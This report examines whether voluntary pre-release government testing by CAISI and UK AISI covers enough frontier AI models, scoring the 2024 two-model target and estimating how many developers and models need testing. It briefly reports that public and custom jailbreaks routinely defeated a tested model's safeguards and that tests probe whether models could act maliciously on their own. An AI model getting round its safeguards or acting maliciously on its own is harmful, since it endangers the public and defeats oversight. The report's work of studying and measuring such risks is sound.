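# Can voluntary government testing before release cover enough frontier AI models?

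## What is voluntary government testing before release?

In pre-release testing, an outside body tests an AI model before the public can use it. The United States and Britain have each run a government office for this work since 2023. Both offices focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that perform at or near the best level of their time. Officials want to test early because a model that could help someone break into a hospital's network or prepare a dangerous pathogen is easier to deal with before millions of people can use it.

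The testing is voluntary, unlike most product safety work. The Associated Press compared it with car safety testing in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* in November 2026. Staff at the US road safety agency crash cars into walls with dummies inside, publish the results and set national standards. An AI tester has to ask the developer for the model, and the developer can release it without asking anyone.

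### One model's path through testing

Suppose a company has trained a new model and plans to release it in a few weeks. It first decides whether to offer the model to a government tester. If it does, the company and the tester must agree on which version to test.

The tested model is often a version that the public will never use. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the American testing centre, reported in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a released model refuse a request for, say, working malware. If they are switched on, the tester learns little from a refusal about whether the model could have done the job. The purpose of removing them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate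 Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, is to understand the model's "unmitigated capabilities". Those capabilities matter because users find wordings that get past safeguards, and a thief who copied the model could remove the safeguards altogether. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to defeat requires a separate test on the version that customers will get.

The testers then check for a short list of dangerous abilities. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, described cyber, biological and chemical risks as the core of the American centre's work. A cyber test typically puts the model in an isolated computer network and asks it to find and exploit a weakness. Biological and chemical tests rely more on questions and planning problems. Specialists grade the answers on whether they would help a non-specialist get past a step that normally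 takes training. A realistic question about a weapon may itself be classified, and the 2026 American agreements support testing in classified environments.

The value of a test result depends on what the testers chose to measure. Choosing well has become harder with AI agents, models that carry out long chains of actions on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods measure only the final outcome, such as whether the agent booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who reads every step will see. No standard process for such checks exists yet. A clean result therefore shows only that these testers did not find the ability they were looking for in this version in the time they had.

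Testers report their findings to the developer, which may strengthen a safeguard, retrain the model, delay the launch, restrict who gets access, or change nothing. The developer alone decides whether and when to release the model. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements. Another listed purpose is to help officials learn what the newest systems can do and how the country compares with foreign competitors, so testing can be useful to a government even when the developer changes nothing.

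### The testing bodies and their powers

The main American tester is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Joe Biden's administration created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its new brief was to reach voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, and assess foreign as well as domestic systems. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably because of an executive order issued in late September. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that the order told federal agencies to write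 "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The centre's role appears not to have changed, since its own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still presents it as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing.

CAISI cannot block a release, demand a model, or order a developer to fix problems found in testing. It relies on agreements that companies are free to decline. Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that the centre still lacked permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. CAISI can test a model already on the market without anyone's consent, as it did with DeepSeek, a Chinese model that it judged weaker than American rivals on several counts. Before release, it needs the developer's consent because only the developer has the model.

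Other parts of the American government can compel developers to act. In mid-June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest systems on national security grounds. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying, according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. The order applied to models already in use and was not part of the testing agreements. Developers may well consider such orders when deciding whether to cooperate with CAISI, but the orders do not give CAISI a veto.

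The centre's place in government has also been shifting. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A month later the Associated Press found that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others thought the new arrangement might bring the centre more attention and money. NIST still issues guidance in the centre's new name, including advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation, but outsiders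 cannot learn from it which models the centre tested or how they performed.

CAISI also draws on other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of government experts that it convenes. These experts may join in evaluations and regularly give feedback. They supply knowledge that a standards agency would not have on its own staff. The taskforce has no announced authority over developers.

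An executive order of June 2026 gave a role to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. The agency's director sets a classified standard for cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that one official does both without an outside check. If a model meets the standard, the government can only request early access, and the developer may decline.

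Britain's counterpart is UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to Associated Press figures, but it has no more legal power over developers. Unlike CAISI, it most wants to test models from companies based abroad, in the United States. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their September 2026 models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That fits poorly with UK AISI's record of testing models before their public release, and neither company had confirmed the report when Kelly wrote. If the report is right, a request from the US government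 was enough to delay UK AISI's access.

Government testers are also separate from the private evaluation firms that developers invite in. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted such firms, although a developer can limit what they see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in the Associated Press's report what role is left for government testing if the largest companies are encouraged to build or hire their own evaluators. Government testers can use classified knowledge, which private firms usually lack, and they don't depend on the developer for money, but these advantages only help if the developer hands over the model.

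### The standing agreements

American testing runs mostly through standing agreements that let the government test a developer's models as they appear. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. These agreements provided for joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, as The Decoder noted in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

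On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is part of SpaceX. It had already renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to match the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios that these partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records what two parties intend to do and usually isn't enforceable in court.

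According to NIST's announcement, the deals allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release, assess them again after deployment and do related research with the developers. The two sides share information, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Testing can also happen in classified settings, which goes beyond the 2025 brief, which referred to unclassified evaluations. NIST added that the drafters had left room to respond quickly as the technology changes.

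The announcement leaves out the terms that would show how much the government can count on. It does not specify how many days CAISI gets a model before launch, which models a developer should submit, whether the developer must wait for the results, or what happens if it skips a model. The voluntary framework that the White House drew up under the June order is also hard to assess. Officials announced on 3 August that they had finalized it but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

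Tom's Hardware concluded in May that every major American frontier developer now took part. But seven weeks later Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, drawing on the New York Times, described Meta as the one major American developer without an agreement. The administration had been pressing the company by email, and Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon. Neither side appears to have announced a signature since. Whether Meta was a holdout, meaning a developer that does not submit a significant model, depends on how good its model was. Engadget rated Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April, as not quite as powerful as other companies' frontier models. If that is right, the government may have lost little by not having an agreement with Meta at the time, though it would lose more with each better model Meta built.

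Meta did sign a different agreement, a White House accord of September 2026, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported the deadlines that officials and companies agreed on 3 December: an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the reported milestones requires a company to give CAISI a model, so signing the accord does not mean that a developer's models are being tested.

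### Four moments in a model's life

A model reaches its users in stages, so "before release" can refer to more than one point in time. The developer's own staff and software use the model first. Selected partners may get access next, then the public, and a series of updates follows.

Anthropic's 2026 models show that outside organisations can use a model that has not been released to the public. Engadget described Mythos 5 as a cybersecurity model available only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, while Fable 5 was meant to bring many of the same abilities to the public. A tester who waited for a public release of Mythos 5 could have waited indefinitely while the partners were already using it.

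In the two American arrangements, "before release" refers to different moments. CAISI's agreements cover evaluation before a model is publicly available. The June order provides for access earlier, up to 30 days before the developer releases a model to "trusted partners". (Engadget described the 30 days as running up to public release, but Reuters and the Federation of American Scientists both describe them as running up to the partner release.) A model that partners had used for two months before CAISI saw it would still count as tested before public release.

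Internal use is the hardest stage for outsiders to see, because a company does not have to tell anyone that a model exists. CAISI has evaluated some models at this stage, but only when developers chose to give it access. Its more than 40 completed evaluations include some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased in May 2026.

Updates make testing harder because a released model keeps changing. A developer may retrain it, connect it to new tools or loosen a safeguard, which makes tests of the old version a less reliable guide to the new one. The agreements allow assessment after deployment, but their public outline doesn't specify when a changed model counts as a new one that should go back to the testers. A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it needs a new review. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the number suggested a revision, but according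 to Kelly it was among the models that American officials wanted to review before their British colleagues did.

### What the tester does not know

A government tester needs to catch the significant models, meaning those whose abilities could change the level of a serious public risk. It does not know how many will appear in the coming year, because that depends on research that has not yet succeeded. It cannot be sure who will build them, since a company that trailed last year may lead this year, and that company may be abroad. It also does not know who will submit them, because a developer can decline, and one that has signed an agreement may still show a model late or only in part. A government that makes any promise about testing therefore has to commit to something before it knows these things. In October 2024, for example, the US government set its AI Safety Institute a target of testing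 at least two models.

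## What did the 2024 promise to test two models amount to?

Joe Biden set the target in one sentence of a long directive, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he signed on 24 October. In section 3.3, he made CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute, the main government contact for developers willing to have their models tested. Under subsection (e)(i), within 180 days and "subject to private sector cooperation", the institute "shall pursue voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier AI models" before their public release.

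The deadline was 22 April 2025. CAISI probably met it, though the models that clearly count all came from one developer. The promise was worded so loosely that CAISI could have complied without testing anything.

### The wording of the target

The word "shall" made the sentence an order, but only to pursue testing. Officials would have obeyed it even if they had written to every developer and all had refused. The phrase "subject to private sector cooperation" confirmed that a refusal would excuse a shortfall. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, asked in *AI #88* (2024), "What do they plan to do when Meta says no?" The drafters had not said, and Meta still had no testing agreement 20 months later.

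The same section gave the Energy Department, which handles nuclear risks, a firmer duty. It had to "complete initial evaluations" of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. The department still needed a developer to supply the model, but once it had one, it was responsible, unlike CAISI, for finishing the work on time.

The memorandum defines a frontier AI model. Section 7 describes "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by widely accepted public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score) or by similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. The definition lists no benchmarks, sets no minimum score and names no official to settle doubtful cases, so "near" could cover the best three models in the world or the best 30. It is based on general ability, which is only loosely related to danger. It would include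 a chatbot that merely equalled its rivals but exclude a specialised biology model, however much that model might help someone make a pathogen.

The promise to test "at least two" models set no minimum number of developers. Two models from one company would meet it, and perhaps two versions of one model would too, because the promise included no rule for when an updated model counts as a new one. The tester also did not have to choose the most capable models available.

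The phrase "prior to their public deployment or release" did not limit earlier use by business partners or set a minimum length for a test. The tests were meant to assess whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. The promise did not specify how thorough the tests had to be, and the word "preliminary" suggests that a first look was enough.

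The closing provisions made the document subject to available funding and gave nobody a right to enforce it in court, so missing a target would have had political consequences at most.

### The two published tests

CAISI and UK AISI published the results of two joint pre-release tests in the last weeks of 2024. The first covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* appeared four weeks later, on 19 November. The second covered o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released it on 5 December, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* appeared 13 days later, on 18 December. The institutes gave each developer their findings before launch.

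It is unclear how long the testers had, because NIST mentioned only a "limited period" of access for both models. As a rough comparison, OpenAI (2025) stated in its safety report on two later models, o3 and o4-mini, that the research nonprofit METR had spent 15 days on them.

A technical report by US AISI (now called CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) describes the procedure for Claude. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might have held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and the software around the model, ran the full set, and wrote up the findings. In many tests the model worked as an agent, with a virtual computer, software tools and a limited number of steps.

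Both tests covered biology, cyber abilities, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards. The table gives the main scores and, in brackets, the best result among the older models the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK AISI: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level solved | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
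| CAISI: improvement made to other AI models, where 100% is the best that people achieved | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI: software engineering tasks solved | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The second row has two figures for o1 because the published figures differ. NIST's summary gives 36%, while the technical report on o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives 46%.

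Most of these differences are small, and NIST warned that smaller ones might fall within the margin of error. The clearest gain was on the public cyber challenges, where o1 solved 18 of the 40, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. The best older model solved 14. In biology, CAISI used multiple-choice questions about practical research and found both models roughly level with their predecessors. Claude scored well below human experts on most of the questions, but it sometimes beat them when CAISI gave it software for analysing DNA and protein sequences.

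The least reassuring finding was that publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, defeated Claude's safeguards in most of CAISI's tests. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and also routinely defeated the safeguards. NIST noted that researchers had found the same weakness in other companies' models, but did not report whether Anthropic changed anything before launch.

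The o1 results are harder to interpret because the version that the institutes received had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. Staff added simple ways for it to recover from errors and ran the full tests again, but US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The tested version also lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's safety report, confirms that the institutes tested "a version of the o1 model" but leaves out their results. A tally of tested models would include o1 without showing that the tests may have understated its abilities.

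### Was the target met?

The upgraded Claude should not count toward the two models. Anthropic released it two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so the pre-release test was already over. (One line of the technical report gives the release date as 10 October, which would also be too early.) A target is supposed to show what an office did after receiving it, and this test would have happened without the memorandum. The test could count on a literal reading, because "within 180 days" sets a deadline but no start date, and CAISI published the results within that period.

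OpenAI's o1 does count, since it came out six weeks into the period. The second and third models, o3 and o4-mini, arrived just before the deadline. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI reported that it had given CAISI early access to both for tests of their cyber and biological abilities. METR's results suggest that even o4-mini, the smaller of the two, was a frontier model. METR estimated that o3 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person about an hour and a half, and o4-mini half of those that would take an hour and a quarter. Both exceeded the other models then available to the public.

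That makes three models, or two if o3 and o4-mini count as a single launch. There is less evidence for the April pair than for o1. OpenAI described the access and its purpose but not CAISI's findings. UK AISI had posted the two earlier joint reports on its blog, but it posted no others before the deadline.

The Biden administration wanted each test to cover four kinds of dangerous ability. If every test had to cover all four, officials probably missed the target, but that reading seems too demanding because they only had to "pursue" preliminary testing. OpenAI listed only cyber and biology for CAISI's work on o3 and o4-mini, although UK AISI also examined autonomy. The published reports on Claude and o1 cover AI development, but neither has a separate section on whether the model would behave maliciously on its own.

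The list excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, for a model released in February 2025, mentions chemical risk analysis by the American and British institutes, but the passage does not make clear whether they had analysed this model or an earlier one. Llama 3.1 405B is excluded because Meta had already released it when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested it together in October and November 2024.

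CAISI had to report on its assessments to the President by 21 July 2025, but the memorandum doesn't require him to publish the report. Mowshowitz had wondered before the November 2024 election whether anyone would get the chance to apply the memorandum. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, about halfway through the 180 days, and that day revoked the 2023 executive order under which Biden's officials had written the memorandum. Three days later he ordered a review of actions taken under the revoked order.

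Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the memorandum. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, still lists the memorandum as enacted and notes no revocation. That is weak evidence that it remained in force, because an archive can easily miss a little-publicized change. OpenAI still gave CAISI access to o3 and o4-mini under the new administration, most likely because of its standing agreement with CAISI, which covered major new models, according to ANSI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). CAISI might well have tested the same models without any target.

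### Why a number is hard to promise

Mowshowitz found it "weird" to set a number of models to test when "we don't know which labs will or won't have models worth testing". He assumed that Google and OpenAI could supply models to test if Anthropic released nothing more for 180 days. OpenAI did, but Google did not sign a testing agreement until May 2026.

A simple calculation shows how much of the outcome is outside the tester's control. Suppose that developers submit qualifying models at random times, independently of one another, at an average rate of *m* per 180 days. The number submitted then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events. The chance of no submission is e^(−m), and the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m). Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance of at least two:

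P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m)

| Average submissions per 180 days (*m*) | None | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

The average, *m*, depends on how many qualifying models developers build and what share of them they submit. Suppose officials expect four frontier models in the period. If developers submit all four, *m* is 4 and the chance of meeting the target is 91%. If they submit half, *m* is 2 and the chance falls to 59%. If they submit a quarter, *m* is 1 and the chance falls to 26%. The tester may be equally competent and hard-working in all three cases.

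Officials who dislike missing targets will therefore promise to test fewer models than they expect to receive. To be 95% sure of receiving two, they would need to expect an average of about 4.7 submissions. If they expected four and promised four, they would miss the target 43% of the time. Promising two would be much safer, but they could then keep the promise by testing only half the models they expected.

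The formula is only a guide, because releases cluster. Companies launch models in families, as OpenAI did with o3 and o4-mini, and they often time launches to answer a rival. If models always came in pairs, an average of two models would mean an average of one launch. The chance of at least two models would then be 63%, close to the 59% in the table, but the chance of none would rise from 14% to 37%.

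Cooperation also clusters by company, since a company that stops cooperating withdraws all its models from testing. All three models that clearly fell within the 180 days came from OpenAI, so the confirmed total would have been zero if OpenAI had refused.

### The case for and against a count

A count is useful mainly because outsiders can check it. A member of Congress or a reporter needs only a list of tests and their dates, and doesn't have to judge which models are dangerous. Scoring the 2024 target also required deciding whether an earlier test counted and whether o4-mini was a separate model, but these disputes are small compared with one over which models could help build a weapon.

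A target number of models and a deadline also give a new office a reason to start testing. CAISI was less than a year old in October 2024, and a new office can always find grounds to delay its first tests until its methods improve. Running the tests showed its staff what could go wrong, including bugs in their own tasks and a model that could not use its tools properly. For the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with cyber, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Staff could also reuse the 40 cyber challenges from the Claude test, which presumably saved preparation. But the target may not be why CAISI started testing, since the agreements and the first test both came before it.

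The strongest objection is Mowshowitz's, that the goal "is to test the models worth testing, not to rack up points". An office that is one model short near the deadline has an incentive to accept whichever model it can get most easily, such as a minor update from a friendly company or a model that nobody expects to be dangerous. A developer aware of the deadline could also bargain for a shorter or narrower test. There is no evidence that either happened in 2024 and 2025, when the agreements already gave CAISI access to models from two leading developers.

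The Llama exercise shows how little a test can involve. The three institutes ran the model on established benchmarks that they described as "likely saturated", meaning that good models already scored too highly for the results to reveal much. Those benchmarks were a sensible choice for practising working together, which was the institutes' aim. But if the target had not specified testing before release, CAISI could have counted Llama as one of its two models.

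A target that only counts models can also be met by testing updated versions of models already released. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced a June 2024 model of the same name, and o1 followed a preview version that had been public since September. Both may well have deserved a test, but under such a target the tester gets the same credit for a light revision as for a large advance. Requiring models from two different developers would reduce the problem, but it would also make the target harder to reach. On the confirmed record, CAISI would have missed it.

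A count also doesn't show how many models went untested. An office that tests two models meets the target whether developers release two frontier models in the period or ten. Its coverage, the share of significant models tested before release, could be complete in the first case but at most a fifth in the second. The report to the President had to summarise the assessments that CAISI had carried out or received from others. The Biden administration could also have required it to list the frontier models that developers had released without an assessment, but did not.

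## How many developers and models might need testing?

The number depends on what counts as a frontier model. Only three developers have led one broad measure of ability since March 2023, but by the end of August 2026 another five were within about seven months of the leader. Five American developers together released at least 43 models in a year. These figures show how much work a tester would take on under each definition. They are not direct counts of the significant models, because nobody can be sure which models are significant before someone tests them.

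### Developers at the top and just behind

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the index since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Testing only the top-scoring model would therefore have required agreements with three companies.

It would also have needed to test often. GPT-4 led for about a year, but no model since has led for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In eight of the 17, one OpenAI model replaced another, so the lead passed between companies only nine times. A new leader appeared every 52 days on average, so a 180-day period like the one Biden set in 2024 would bring three or four.

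Which model is the most capable is also uncertain. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. In an earlier Epoch AI table, GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead. Testing only the top-scoring model would leave out others whose scores are too close to show which is more capable.

A wider definition would include every developer within a few months of the top. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point gap equals about six months. Converting each developer's gap to months at that rate gives the following counts for the end of August 2026.

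| Distance from the best score | Developers | Added at this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 5 months | 4 | Google, Moonshot |
| 6 months | 6 | Alibaba, xAI |
| 7 months | 8 | Meta, DeepSeek |
| 12 months | 10 | Z.ai, Thinking Machines |

Moving the cut-off from four months to seven raises the number of developers from two to eight. Three of the eight (Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek) are Chinese, and an American or British tester would probably find it harder to get their models early. The cut-offs are also imprecise, because the margin of error around a typical score spans about four points, or more than three months of progress.

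A single release can change the number of developers near the top. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. Unless other developers had improved their models in the meantime, that left only OpenAI and Anthropic within six months of the top, even though the other developers' models were no less capable than before.

### All the versions released in a year

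Counting models instead of developers produces much larger numbers. Epoch AI scored 75 models that 13 developers released in the year to 31 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta released 43 of them in 36 launches, or about one launch every ten days.

The launches were unevenly spaced. On 8 and 9 July 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Meta released five models, three of which were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A tester with enough staff for the year's average rate of launches would have struggled that week.

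Many of the 43 were small, cheap versions that scored well below the best model, and a tester could reasonably skip most of them. Updates are harder to skip. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with a score of 149.2 and an updated V4 Pro in August with a score of 155.2, a gain equal to about five months of progress in the best score. A tester who skipped the August version as a minor update would have missed that gain.

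Even 75 is a minimum, since Epoch scores only models for which it has enough benchmark results. Its list can therefore leave out a model that a government badly needs to test. The September list, for example, omits Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that outside partners were using in April 2026. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began.

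### Models above a compute threshold

Some governments have set rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. This compute threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used 10^26, ten times as much.

In a list that ends in mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models from 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP of training compute and could not rule out another 22. It put only two above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Developers often keep their compute figures private, and Epoch rated its estimates as high-precision for nine of the 33. It estimated many of the others from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested that method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

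Epoch AI has since published estimates for three newer models: Grok 4, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Adding them brings the known total to at least 36 models above 10^25, including three above 10^26. The real totals are probably higher, because Epoch has no estimate for most of the closed models released in 2026.

These lists count training runs, so they treat several releases built on one run as a single model. For example, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 came from further training of V3, even though R1 scored almost seven points higher than V3 on the capabilities index. The lists also include video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which a tester looking for cyber or biological dangers could probably ignore.

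### Forecasts to 2028

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would pass each threshold. They started with the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average that gives three times as much weight to a detailed outside forecast (3.4-fold) as to the growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 (6.3-fold).

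They assumed that developers would spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023, they assigned roughly 90% of this training compute to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run, and most of the rest to the next size down. Finally, they drew models at random until they had used up the compute, and repeated this 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the size of the largest run.

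The table gives their median forecasts, followed in brackets by the range they considered 90% likely. The middle columns are running totals, and the last column counts only the models released that year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
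| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

More new models cross a fixed compute threshold every year because training runs keep growing. On the median forecast, 22 models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. If the threshold instead rises with the largest training run to date, about 15 new models would cross it each year.

That steadiness comes partly from the method's assumption that developers will keep dividing their compute among large and small models in roughly the same way. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI, using a different method, expected 11 such models in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56. An office could plan for about 15 a year but should expect twice as many in some years.

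Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. But they had also used data from those years to build the method, which makes the test weaker. Some of the ranges were also wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023.

Later counts allow a fairer test of the forecasts. The known total of 36 models above 10^25 is within the range forecast for the end of 2025, though below the median. The three known models above 10^26 are at the bottom of the 2025 range and far short of the 12 that Kumar and Manning gave as the low end for 2026. Epoch's May 2025 forecast also looks too high. Epoch predicted about 30 such models by the start of 2027, and about 10 even if investment stalled. The two forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement adds little. The forecast for the steadier measure, the number of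 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, also looks a little high. It was at least seven for models released in 2025, while Epoch's estimates put the number at six.

Secrecy could explain much of the shortfall. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. With one million H100s, a developer could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, each using more than 10^25 FLOP.

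Developers may also have chosen smaller runs than the forecasters expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described how the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 added to doubts inside AI companies about ever larger training runs. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 used about a seventh as much training compute as Grok-3, an earlier model. In September 2026 it still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run. Public evidence does not show whether developers have avoided larger runs or just not disclosed them.

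### Why the list of developers keeps changing

A government could try to avoid these problems by naming the developers it wants to test, but the past two years suggest that such a list would soon be out of date. The table shows how many points behind the best model four developers' models were when released, based on Epoch AI's scores.

| Developer | Close to the top | Further behind | Latest model by August 2026 |
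|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.0 (Llama 3.1, July 2024) | 11.6 (Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025) | 7.3 (Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026) |
| xAI | 0.6 (Grok 4, July 2025) | 9.4 (Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026) | 6.3 (Grok 4.6, August 2026) |
| DeepSeek | 3.0 (R1, January 2025) | 12.5 (V4 Pro, April 2026) | 7.3 (updated V4 Pro, August 2026) |
| Mistral | 2.5 (Large 2, July 2024) | 11.7 (Medium 3, May 2025) | 19.2 (Medium 3.5, April 2026) |

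An official listing developers to test in mid-2024 would have included Meta and the French company Mistral. A year later, both looked safe to drop. Meta then recovered much of the lost ground with its Muse models, while Mistral fell further behind. xAI came within a point of the lead in July 2025, slipped back, and then partly caught up.

Specialists also find it hard to predict which developers will be at the frontier. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers training frontier models. Sixteen months later, xAI was about five months behind the leader and Mistral was well over a year behind. Inflection had no model among the 75 that Epoch scored.

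New competitors can arrive quickly. Moonshot's best score rose by more than six points when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, which made it the third-best developer in the index. At the end of August it was still narrowly ahead of Google. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, had no scored models until that month. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, also develops AI models but had none scored by September, so an official who relied on the index would have overlooked it.

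Established developers' releases can also be hard to predict. Google led the index for 23 days in late 2025 and released its next large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. From then until the end of August, Epoch's data include only smaller Google models, among them Gemini 3.5 Flash but no Gemini 3.5 Pro. A tester who had set aside staff for 3.5 Pro would still have been waiting at the end of August.

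A developer with a testing agreement isn't always competitive, either. Microsoft signed one with CAISI in May 2026 but had no model of its own among the 75.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

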